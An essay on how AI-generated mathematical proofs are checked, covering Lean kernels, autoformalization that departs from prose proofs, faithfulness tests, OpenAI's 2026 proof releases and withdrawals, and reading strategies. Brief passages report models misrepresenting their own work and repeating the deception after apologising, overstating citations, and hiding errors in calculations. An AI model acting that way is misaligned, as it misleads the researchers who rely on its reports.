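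Some risk remains because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. A false proof would now go undetected only if both programs accepted it, and they share very little underlying software. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says external kernels can't yet handle the billion-line libraries that some people are proposing.

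A flaw in Lean's logic would be worse than a bug in one kernel, because every correct kernel would have it. In his assessment of Lean's reliability, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates ordinary set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. *Lean4Lean* credits Mario Carneiro with a similar consistency result for Lean's own logic. A contradiction in Lean's logic would mean a contradiction in a slightly stronger form of the set theory that mathematicians already rely on. I am much less worried about the logic than about the statement being proved.

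### A proved theorem with an unchecked prose proof

Most mathematicians will read the prose paper that comes with a formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean may not have checked the argument in that paper, though readers may assume it has. Their simplest example is the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this correct proof of the theorem, but the prose proof is still wrong.

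Bastounis and colleagues trace this to how autoformalization works. The AI revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks only whether the code proves the formal statement, so nothing in this process checks whether the code follows the prose proof. If the prose proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

They found two such departures in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function *F* on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined) and an operation *N* that differentiates in a fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of the function that *N* turns into *F*, which they write as *N*⁻¹*F*:

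- **In the paper:** *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* control *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F*.
- **In the Lean code:** *m* + 5 derivatives of *F* control *m* derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F*.

The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about *F*. The paper's version still looks right, given an earlier bound it relies on. The proof splits *F* into waves with frequencies *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, each wave is at most a constant times 1/|*k*|^(*m* + 4) in size. Undoing *N* multiplies this by at most about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives by |*k*|^*m*, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies with |*k*| near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and a different sum.

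The other difference concerns the fluid's pressure. The paper bounds an integral using the local size of a difference between two velocities, while the Lean bound also uses the local size of that difference's gradient. The two proofs apply different inequalities, and neither bound clearly implies the other. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

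Neither example casts doubt on the formal theorem, since the Lean proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that OpenAI's prose proof is wrong, but they conclude that the prose needs the same peer review as any other paper. That seems right, and it matters most to someone who wants to reuse a lemma. For example, a mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 with *m* + 4 derivatives can't rely on the Lean certificate for it.

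They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts. It doesn't show how often a translator fails on ordinary papers. People also read those papers without a method that works in every case.

In *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, Villatoro (2026) replied that such differences are unsurprising. He read the paper's 166 pages twice and found the ideas convincing but the explanation incomplete in places. He is sure that an AI wrote the paper from the finished Lean proof, without access to the working notes of the agents that found the proof. He therefore thinks people need to check all 423,500 lines of the Lean code, because one conceptual error would invalidate the proof.

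Villatoro is right to separate the code from the paper, but he asks for too much reading. A working kernel rejects any false step. A conceptual error can survive only in the final statement and the definitions it uses, which are a small part of the code.

### Testing whether a translation is faithful

No program can certify that a formal statement means what a person intended, but several tests can expose a bad translation. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine three kinds:

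- **Meaning.** One model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean back into English without seeing the comments in the code, and a judge compares this translation with the original. Removing the comments matters because they may describe what the author meant to write.
- **Numbers.** A program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. This can expose a wrong sign, but it may miss a formula that fails at only a few points.
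- **Emptiness.** A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction.

They added the third test after a formula about Fresnel integrals, which arise in optics, passed the back-translation. The English matched the source, but the Lean version's assumptions could not all be true, so any conclusion would have followed from them.

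The table compares the combined method with GPT-5.5 as a single judge. The counts of wrong statements come from the published totals.

| Test set | Wrong statements accepted: combined | Wrong statements accepted: GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged: combined | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas for special functions | 5 of 289 | 28 of 289 | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 3 of 106 | 10 of 106 | 38.4% | 11.4% |
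| Undergraduate problems | 14 of 204 | 26 of 204 | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method let through far fewer wrong statements, but it flagged up to 45% of the correct ones. Mei and Douglas chose to make it this strict. The strictness creates less work here than it would for whole proofs, because a person can judge a flagged statement by reading a few lines. The first test set somewhat favours their method, since they built the set from their own project and included deliberate mistakes based on errors that had occurred there.

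Definitions need a different test. Before Theo formalizes a theorem, it lists well-known facts about each new definition and tries to prove them. Suppose it defined a prime as a number divisible only by 1 and itself. The definition would wrongly include 1, and Theo would fail to prove that 1 is not prime. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare these facts to the small tests that programmers write for each part of a program. A proof attempt can also fail because a correct definition is awkward to use. Theo tries again in either case.

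Theo also tries to follow the paper's own argument, something Bastounis and colleagues found missing. Human experts confirmed that its formalizations kept the original proof strategies. In one case, following the original argument exposed a gap in a proof that a leading computer science conference had published. A system free to prove the result another way might have avoided the gap without anyone noticing it.

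### What a model gains by formalizing its own proof

If a model formalizes its own proof, a proof assistant can catch errors that the model misses. Several AI checkers accepted Aletheia A's false claim about Euler characteristics, but Lean would have rejected it, and the model would have had to find another argument or report no solution.

The base rate of correct proofs also matters much less than it does for a prose verifier. If the kernel is sound, every proof it accepts establishes its formal statement, however many wrong candidates the model also produced, so the developer can let the model try thousands of times without lowering precision.

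This holds only if someone finalizes the statement before the search begins. If the model can also rewrite the statement, each attempt gives it another chance to find a misreading that is easy to prove. During its own proof searches, Theo therefore restores the original statement and recompiles the proof, in case the model has changed the statement.

Certified lemmas are also safer to build on, because the small risks of error in a chain of ten lemmas no longer add up. Taylor uses them as checkpoints. A paper of more than 100 pages in his field usually has five or six parts that must fit together at the end, and he can take more risks with one part once Lean has verified another.

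A model can still make several kinds of error:

- It can prove a theorem that differs from the one intended, or base the right-looking theorem on a faulty definition.
- It can state a cited result too strongly when entering it as an axiom.
- It can correct a mistake in the Lean version and leave it in the prose.
- It can give up on a correct proof because the library lacks the definitions it needs, or because it runs out of time.

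When a model can't formalize a proof, the proof may be wrong, or it may be correct but too hard to translate, in which case the rejection is false. A developer who releases only certified proofs will therefore withhold some correct ones, mostly in fields that Mathlib covers poorly.

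## What laboratories checked before publishing, and what was found afterwards

In 2026, AI companies published one proof that outside mathematicians had read, several that Lean had checked, and hundreds that had no certificate. The table compares the four main releases.

| Release | Results | Check before publication | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, OpenAI | A disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Outside mathematicians read the proof | A mathematician improved the construction |
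| August, OpenAI | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | Lean accepted a proof of each | No confirmed error in a main result, but reviewers could not fully check one prose proof |
| October, OpenAI | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Lean accepted complete proofs for about 42% | OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 within days |
| November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The proof was itself Lean code | Several independent kernels accepted it within about a day |

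### May: outside readers check one proof

The unit distance conjecture says that, for *n* points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) ran an unreleased model on a collection of Erdős problems, and one of its answers gave arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*.

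OpenAI privately asked Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians to verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Nine mathematicians explained the argument in a companion paper. The model's proof gave no value for δ, and Sawin showed that 0.014 works. His improvement is better evidence that the proof is correct than a simple statement that it is, because a reader has to understand an argument to strengthen it.

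This kind of check is hard to repeat at scale, because giving each of October's 372 problems nine expert readers would take more than 3,300 assignments. OpenAI did not say how many problems were in the collection, so readers cannot tell from the release how often the model's other answers were right.

### August: ten Lean proofs and a human audit

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the next release. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of all ten.

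OpenAI selected these ten results. Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. All ten proofs were certified, which is good evidence for those theorems, but because the results were selected, this doesn't measure the precision of the model's own checks.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 human reviews of the manuscripts, with at least one on each result. They found no confirmed error in any main result that still stood. They had organised the reviews and written some of them, so they were partly judging their own work. The reviews vary in depth, and several reviewers accepted difficult steps without rederiving them.

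One reviewer did report an error in the proof about quantum games, but later withdrew the objection. The proof requires the average probability of failing a round to exceed a certain threshold. The manuscript marks failure with a bar over a symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula referred to success instead. The reviewer's objection was sound for the altered formula, and could even have supported a counterexample to it, but it didn't apply to the formula in the manuscript.

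An AI verifier that reads extracted text could reject a correct proof for the same reason. A developer should give the verifier the original source file where possible, and check any objection about a sign, bar or index against the typeset page.

The least settled report concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Lean has accepted a proof of the formal theorem, so the main uncertainty is whether a reader can reconstruct the argument from the prose.

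Later research supports some of the other results. OpenAI proved that finding the lattice point closest to a given target is hard to approximate even within a factor of *n*^(1/400). Song, a researcher outside the project, then raised the exponent to just under 1/8. If the two papers define the problem the same way, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's. Another researcher, Zhou, independently disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture with a single pair of groups. Zhou's work confirms that the conjecture is false, but does not reproduce the infinite family of such groups given by OpenAI's theorem.

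### November: a proof released as code

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge posted the proof as a four-page note and Lean source code, without a paper. The code is 17 million lines long, so outsiders checked it with software. They used the four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

By that evening, Sutherland (2026) had reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels also accepted the full proof, Nanoda in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three.

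The statement Alpöge proved was unusually easy to trust. It was the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a public library that specialists had vetted, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The definition also fits on a few lines. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes the point 1, where the function has no finite value.

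The version of con-leche that came with the latest release of Lean stopped without a verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", and a newer version of con-leche then accepted the proof. An automatic filter that treated every failure to accept as a rejection would have discarded a correct proof.

The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and all had produced the same exported proof file. The kernels checked this file, which is plain data, so malicious commands in the source code could not have interfered with the check.

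Such a check requires the whole proof. On 20 November, the day the Riemann proof came out, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge also posted a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force, along with 600,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that they had not released the numerical part. Until they do, others can check the Lean library but not the complete argument.

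### October: 722 manuscripts with mixed checks

OpenAI's October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. The company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of results.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in the release and special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Only 21% were counterexamples, which are sometimes easy to check by calculation, so most of the release consisted of general arguments that someone would have to follow step by step.

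OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average released result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost of such a result at $100 to $1,000. The model tried nearly 11 problems for every one that led to a release. If each unsuccessful attempt used as much computing power as a successful one, the total would be about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per released result.

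Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI said its standard procedure had not produced one of the strongest results, the proof about the zeros of the zeta function. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The announcement does not explain how OpenAI chose which results to release. It omits how many candidate proofs the model wrote for each problem, what checks a prose proof had to pass, and how many proofs failed them. Readers would need this information to work out the precision and false rejection rate of the company's filter.

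### A wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one mistake, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

The mistake was a sign given as +1 that should have been −1. With the correct sign, a count that the argument needed to be zero was not zero. As a simplified example, +1 and −1 add to 0, but if the first number should have been −1, the total is −2. A proof that depends on the terms cancelling then fails, even if every other line is correct.

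None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. A Lean proof would have prevented this error, because the kernel would have rejected the false step. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean proofs were more reliable. If 58% of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, a randomly placed error had a 58% chance of being in one of them. The other two withdrawals followed from the first, so they add little evidence.

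OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界, the company repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated an old citation. A spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. Each withdrawn manuscript now carries an explanation of its flaw.

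More mistakes came to light in November. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, a system in which one agent flags possible errors and another tries to confirm them, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's own model had missed these mistakes, but they did not overturn the papers' main conclusions. The group that built OSVerify wrote the report and has an interest in showing that the system works.

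### What three withdrawals can show

The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, include only errors that somebody had found within a day and that OpenAI had judged beyond repair. Most of the manuscripts had not been read closely, so the withdrawal rate does not show that the other 99.6% were correct, or that the manuscripts met a standard of 99% precision.

The true number depends on how many of the fatal errors people had found by then:

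manuscripts with a fatal error = 3 / (share of those errors already found)

If readers found one in ten of the manuscripts with fatal errors, there were about 30 such manuscripts (4%). If they found one in fifty, there were 150 (21%). Nobody knows what share they found, so the three withdrawals give only a minimum for the error rate.

The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Adding the 14 revised manuscripts raises it from 0.4% to 2.4%, although one of those revisions may have only added a citation. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 preprints, but those mistakes left the main conclusions standing. If the 11 preprints were a random sample, at least about 76% of all the manuscripts would probably contain such a mistake. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* does not present them as a random sample, and a group testing an error-finding tool might well start with papers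 that look doubtful.

Careful readers find errors in human papers too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) states the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the field's most selective journals in Lean, then uses AI models to look for mistakes. In seven papers (14%), the theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would probably have supplied them without noticing.

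That 14% doesn't mean *Annals* papers are less reliable than OpenAI's. The researchers examined all 50 statements, whereas the OpenAI figure depends on which manuscripts people happened to read. Several of OpenAI's revisions also corrected statements or assumptions, so a missing assumption of this kind would probably have led to a revision and not be counted among the three withdrawals.

To estimate the error rate, experts would have to choose manuscripts at random and read each one in full. They would need to read a few hundred without finding a fatal error to show that 99% were correct. An AI reviewer could make a first pass, but its failure to find an error would be only weak evidence that a manuscript was correct. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds and missed an error that OSVerify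 later found.

### The problems without a result

OpenAI released nothing on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems. It is tempting to take this as evidence of a strict filter that made the model abstain. Each of those problems could have ended in one of several ways:

- The model found no proof and reported that it had failed.
- It wrote a wrong proof, and a check correctly discarded it.
- It wrote a correct proof, and a check wrongly discarded it.
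- It wrote a correct proof, but OpenAI held the result back because it was already known, of little interest or not ready to publish.

Only the third case is a false rejection. OpenAI has not published figures that separate it from the others, so readers can't tell from the public totals how many correct proofs the filter discarded, if any.

OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a coverage of roughly 9%, or about 6% if only the claimed full solutions are counted. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The problems may have been harder this time, the model may have had less computing power per problem, or the company may have applied a stricter check. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

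### Errors spread through papers that cite one another

The two dependent manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew may have contained no faulty reasoning of their own. A verifier that assumed the cited construction was valid could have correctly found that every step followed. OpenAI would still have had to withdraw both, because checking each paper separately shows only that its theorem is true if the results it cites are true.

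Other results in the release depend on one another in the same way. One manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that had been open for decades. The 62-page manuscript relies on two other new theorems from the release, so the risks of error add up as they do in a chain of lemmas. No one had confirmed either theorem when Leech and colleagues wrote about them.

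One of those supporting papers is dated 7 October, a day later than the paper that relies on it. The later date may only reflect a small revision, but a list of citations doesn't show whether the revision affects the paper that relies on it. If a correction weakens a theorem, a paper that cites the old version may need a condition that the new version no longer provides.

A filter for a large release therefore has to track dependencies as well as individual proofs. A developer could do this as follows:

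1. For each proof, record every result it uses from the same release, and which version.
2. Give the proof the status of its weakest support. A paper that passed every check but relies on an unchecked theorem counts as unchecked.
3. Check the results that support the most other papers first.
4. When a result fails, suspend everything that relies on it, directly or through other papers, until someone has examined how each paper uses it.

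Suspending a dependent paper is better than automatically withdrawing it, because the paper may rely only on the part of the result that is still true. There may also be another way to prove the missing fact.

Lean does much of this automatically. If a paper's theorem rested on an unproved result from another paper, `#print axioms` would list that result no matter how many lemmas lay between them. There is no such command for proofs written in prose, but Danus, another system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, comes close to providing one. Its agents work as a research group and share a network of verified facts, in which each fact is linked to the ones it relies on.

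The same record can show when a paper has gained better support. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function and the related Dirichlet L-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. This result has a Lean proof, and at least four other manuscripts in the release cite it. The code Alpöge released in November proves the stronger statement that all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Anything in the four manuscripts that needs only the October theorem would therefore stand even if OpenAI's proof were wrong.

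## Deciding how long to read an unverified machine proof

Most of the results in OpenAI's October release came without a complete Lean proof, so a mathematician who wants to use one has to decide whether to read it and for how long. Checking a proof is slow even when a human wrote it. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, mostly editors of mathematics journals, who said that refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average. One thought 50 hours was not unusual, and another had once spent about six weeks doing nothing but refereeing. At nine hours each, the 722 manuscripts would take about 6,500 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person.

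### How mathematicians choose what to read

Referees look first for the outline of the argument, then for the step where the difficulty must lie. Few read a paper line by line. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees would open a 70-page paper on a well-known question at page 37, having worked out that "this is where the action has to be". Referees skip parts that seem plausible and slow down where a result looks too strong, a method looks too weak, or the amount of detail suddenly changes.

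The mathematicians interviewed also consider who wrote the paper. Many read an established author's proofs less closely than a new PhD's, because they can't spend weeks on everything. They trust authors only in the subjects those authors know well, and they remember who has been careless. All of them hold the author primarily responsible for errors.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) how to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Several of his signs concern presentation, such as not using TeX (the standard typesetting software for mathematics), ignoring earlier work, or spending pages on definitions that every reader knows. He estimates that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs.

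Other signs are mathematical. The argument would prove something much stronger that may be false, contradicts a known impossibility result, or uses techniques that seem too weak for the problem. The preprint that prompted the list claimed a fast method for telling whether two networks have the same structure. Three of Aaronson's readers thought it looked good, but the author withdrew the claim after a bug was found. Aaronson also links to an argument that the approach, if sound, would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

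### Why these signals are weaker for machine proofs

Good presentation used to be evidence that a proof was right, because it took years of training to write like a specialist, and people with that training seldom made elementary mistakes. Models produce clean TeX and fluent prose whether or not the proof is right. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao says that flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface, and that their errors are subtle until someone spots them, when they look stupid. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid similarly felt that nobody who understood the words would make the mistakes he saw in the first round of First Proof.

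In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes three mistakes that worry him when he works with AI models: an extra assumption slipped into the proof, a construction called natural without a check that it is compatible with the rest, and a theorem used where it doesn't apply. A model can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and Idrissi warns that polishing the text can make the mistake harder to notice.

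Bad writing isn't a reliable sign that a proof is wrong, either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who tried to read OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on the night of its release. She had worked for years towards the conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. She found much of the proof unclear and compared it to something written by a person on psychedelics. But the proof had a Lean certificate, so a reader who rejected it for its prose would have dismissed a major theorem.

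Human authors tend to write more where the argument is hard, but Idrissi finds that models spend several paragraphs on elementary points and mention the key one only in a passing phrase. A referee who concentrates on the most detailed passage of a machine proof may therefore miss the key point.

Laborious or ordinary techniques are weaker evidence against a machine proof than against a human one. Aaronson argued that if standard manipulations could solve a famous problem, somebody would have done it already. But people get bored, and Howlett reports that on one First Proof problem, a model carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had identified but found too tedious to pursue. The test for conclusions that are too strong still works, because it doesn't depend on the author's patience or skill.

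Reputation is the hardest signal to replace. A model has no career to lose, and Idrissi points out that it might perform differently after an update, in another subject, or on problems selected in a new way. He would keep auditing systems independently even after they had earned some trust. Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the October manuscripts name only "OpenAI" as their author, so readers can't ask whether the author is a specialist.

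A referee can also question a human author. Nick Katz, who refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, sent Wiles frequent questions by email. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. A reader can question a model too, but the answers may be no more reliable than the proof. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda describes a model that misrepresented what it had done, apologized when she caught it, and then did the same thing again.

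### Reading in stages

A reader can put the cheapest checks first and stop as soon as one finds a serious fault:

1. **Read the statement.** Compare it with the question as specialists understand it. This catches proofs of the wrong theorem, such as a special case, a version with an added assumption, or a trivial reading of an ambiguous term.
2. **Find out who checked what.** This catches proofs that rest on an unchecked or withdrawn result. It also shows which errors somebody has already ruled out.
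3. **Test special cases.** Put small numbers into the formulas, and apply the argument to a similar problem with a known answer. This catches wrong signs, missing conditions and arguments that prove too much.
4. **Find the step that carries the difficulty.** This catches gaps, circular arguments and proofs that assume the hard part.
5. **Check that step's citations.** Open each source and compare the exact theorem, including its conditions. This catches invented, overstated and misapplied results.
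6. **Read the whole proof.** This catches errors in long calculations and in the way the parts fit together.

At the second stage, a Lean proof that passes Buzzard's four questions counts most, followed by a named specialist's endorsement of the whole argument. Approval from other models counts less. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find errors, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation because the models' errors are not independent.

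At the third stage, a reader can tell that a proof is wrong without finding the false line. For example, 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with up to three variables each. A commenter on Aaronson's post describes a common wrong argument that no fast algorithm can solve it. The argument is that the number of possible choices grows exponentially, and ruling out each one takes at least some time. But the same reasoning applies when each condition has only two variables, and that problem does have a fast algorithm, so the argument must contain an error.

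For the fourth stage, it helps to know where earlier attempts on the problem got stuck. A reader who doesn't know can ask which step would fail if the theorem lost its main assumption. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees describes a typical gap as a spot "where a miracle happens": everything before and after it is clear, but the reader can't see how to get from line three to line four. In a machine proof, words such as "natural" and "standard" are good places to look for such a gap.

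Sometimes the hard step is a citation, as when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its answer to a First Proof problem on a theorem that the cited paper does not contain. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that models will cite a real result but overstate it. A missing citation is harder to detect because the reader has nothing to look up. Kolda suspected a missing citation only because two AI systems had given her similar solutions, which suggested a common source.

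Litt also says that models bury crucial mistakes inside tedious calculations. The wrong sign that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts is roughly this kind of mistake, and a reader who stopped after the fifth stage could easily have missed it. Even someone who reads the whole proof can miss a serious mistake. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often, someone finds it later while trying to use the result, and that person is often the author.

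Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, suggests that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem. His evidence comes from 51 reviews by George Bergman, who carefully read the papers he reviewed. One reviewer's papers may not be typical, so the figure is rough.

### When a full reading is worth the time

Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has a 30% chance of being correct, a full reading takes 40 hours, and a correct result is worth 60 hours of the reader's time. Reading the proof immediately has an expected value of 0.3 × 60 = 18 hours but takes 40, so it is not worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of correctness exceeded 40/60, or about 67%.

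Suppose the reader has some quick tests, each of which catches 60% of the wrong proofs that reach it and never rejects a right one. Of 100 such proofs, 30 are right and 70 are wrong. The first test leaves 28 wrong proofs, so the chance that a surviving proof is correct rises to 30/58, or 52%. The second leaves about 11 wrong proofs, and the chance rises to 73%. Reading a proof that passes both tests is then worth 44 hours and still takes 40, so it is worthwhile.

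The tests take time too. After two tests, the reader has about 41 proofs left out of 100. Reading them all takes 1,648 hours and yields 30 correct results worth 1,800 hours, a gain of 152 hours. But the reader has also run 158 tests, 100 in the first round and 58 in the second. The procedure therefore gives a net gain only if each test takes less than about 58 minutes.

The table shows the effect of planning more tests. The last two columns are averages over every proof the reader starts with, including those that fail a test.

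| Tests passed before reading | Chance the proof is correct | Value of reading, in hours (cost 40) | Average gain, ignoring the cost of tests | Average gain if each test takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 18 | −22 | −22 |
| 1 | 52% | 31 | −5.2 | −6.2 |
| 2 | 73% | 44 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 87% | 52 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 94% | 57 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

If each test takes an hour, the reader should plan at least three tests or skip such proofs. But a reader who has already run two tests has used those two hours either way, and gains almost four hours on average by reading a proof that passed both.

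These figures assume that each test finds errors the earlier ones missed, which is a good reason to compare the statement, try special cases and open the cited sources rather than ask one model to check the proof three times.

The example also assumes that a wrong proof takes the full 40 hours to read, but a reader can stop after finding a fatal error. If that happens after 20 hours on average, reading all 100 proofs takes 2,600 hours, which still exceeds the return of 1,800 hours. After one test, reading the remaining 58 proofs takes 1,760 hours, so one test is enough to make reading worthwhile if it takes less than about 24 minutes per proof.

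The starting chance that a proof is correct matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's precision of 70% on First Proof's October problems would make reading worthwhile at once, at 42 hours against 40. If the chance were 6.5%, as with Aletheia's answers to the open Erdős problems, four tests would be needed to raise it to 73%. This fits Google DeepMind's remark that researchers would trade some capability for accuracy.

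If a paper comes with a Lean proof and the reader has confirmed that the formal statement matches the one in the paper, the chance that the theorem is true is close to 100%. The reader can then use the theorem without reading the proof, so a full reading adds only what the reader learns from the argument. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 60 by 100% and conclude that the reader should now spend 40 hours on the proof.

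Suppose 45 of the 60 hours' value comes from being able to use the theorem and 15 from understanding why it is true. With a Lean certificate, the reader gets the 45 by checking the statement, which takes perhaps an hour, and reading the proof for another 40 hours would add only 15. If understanding accounts for 45 and use for 15, reading could add as much as 45 and may be worthwhile. But Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the prose, so reading for 40 hours is justified only if the chance that the prose proof is sound exceeds 40/45, or about 89%.

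### New rules for releasing and reviewing proofs

Readers could decide which proofs to read more quickly if AI laboratories told them more. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead. According to AGMAI, its members are unpaid for this work and have no power over any company's decisions.

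AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's large release. In it, AGMAI asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Because laboratories are running these tests anyway, AGMAI also gives rules for publishing the results.

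If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual route applies, with a preprint, a journal submission and talks. If nobody understands the proof yet, the laboratory should:

- search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the conventional style, with precise statements;
- deposit it in a repository that no AI laboratory controls and that records later changes;
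- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost;
- formalize the proof as far as possible, with a challenge file for Comparator, and state clearly what remains informal;
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve;
- help pay for people to understand the result, through existing nonprofit institutions that decide how to spend the money.

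The rules on citations and formalization would save readers the most time, because they provide much of what readers need for the second and fifth stages. None of the rules provides a starting chance like the 30% in the example, so readers need audits of the kind Idrissi recommends to get one.

OpenAI says it drew on these recommendations, but it followed them only in part. It put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository, though it says it is exploring community-hosted alternatives, and it published prompts for only ten results.

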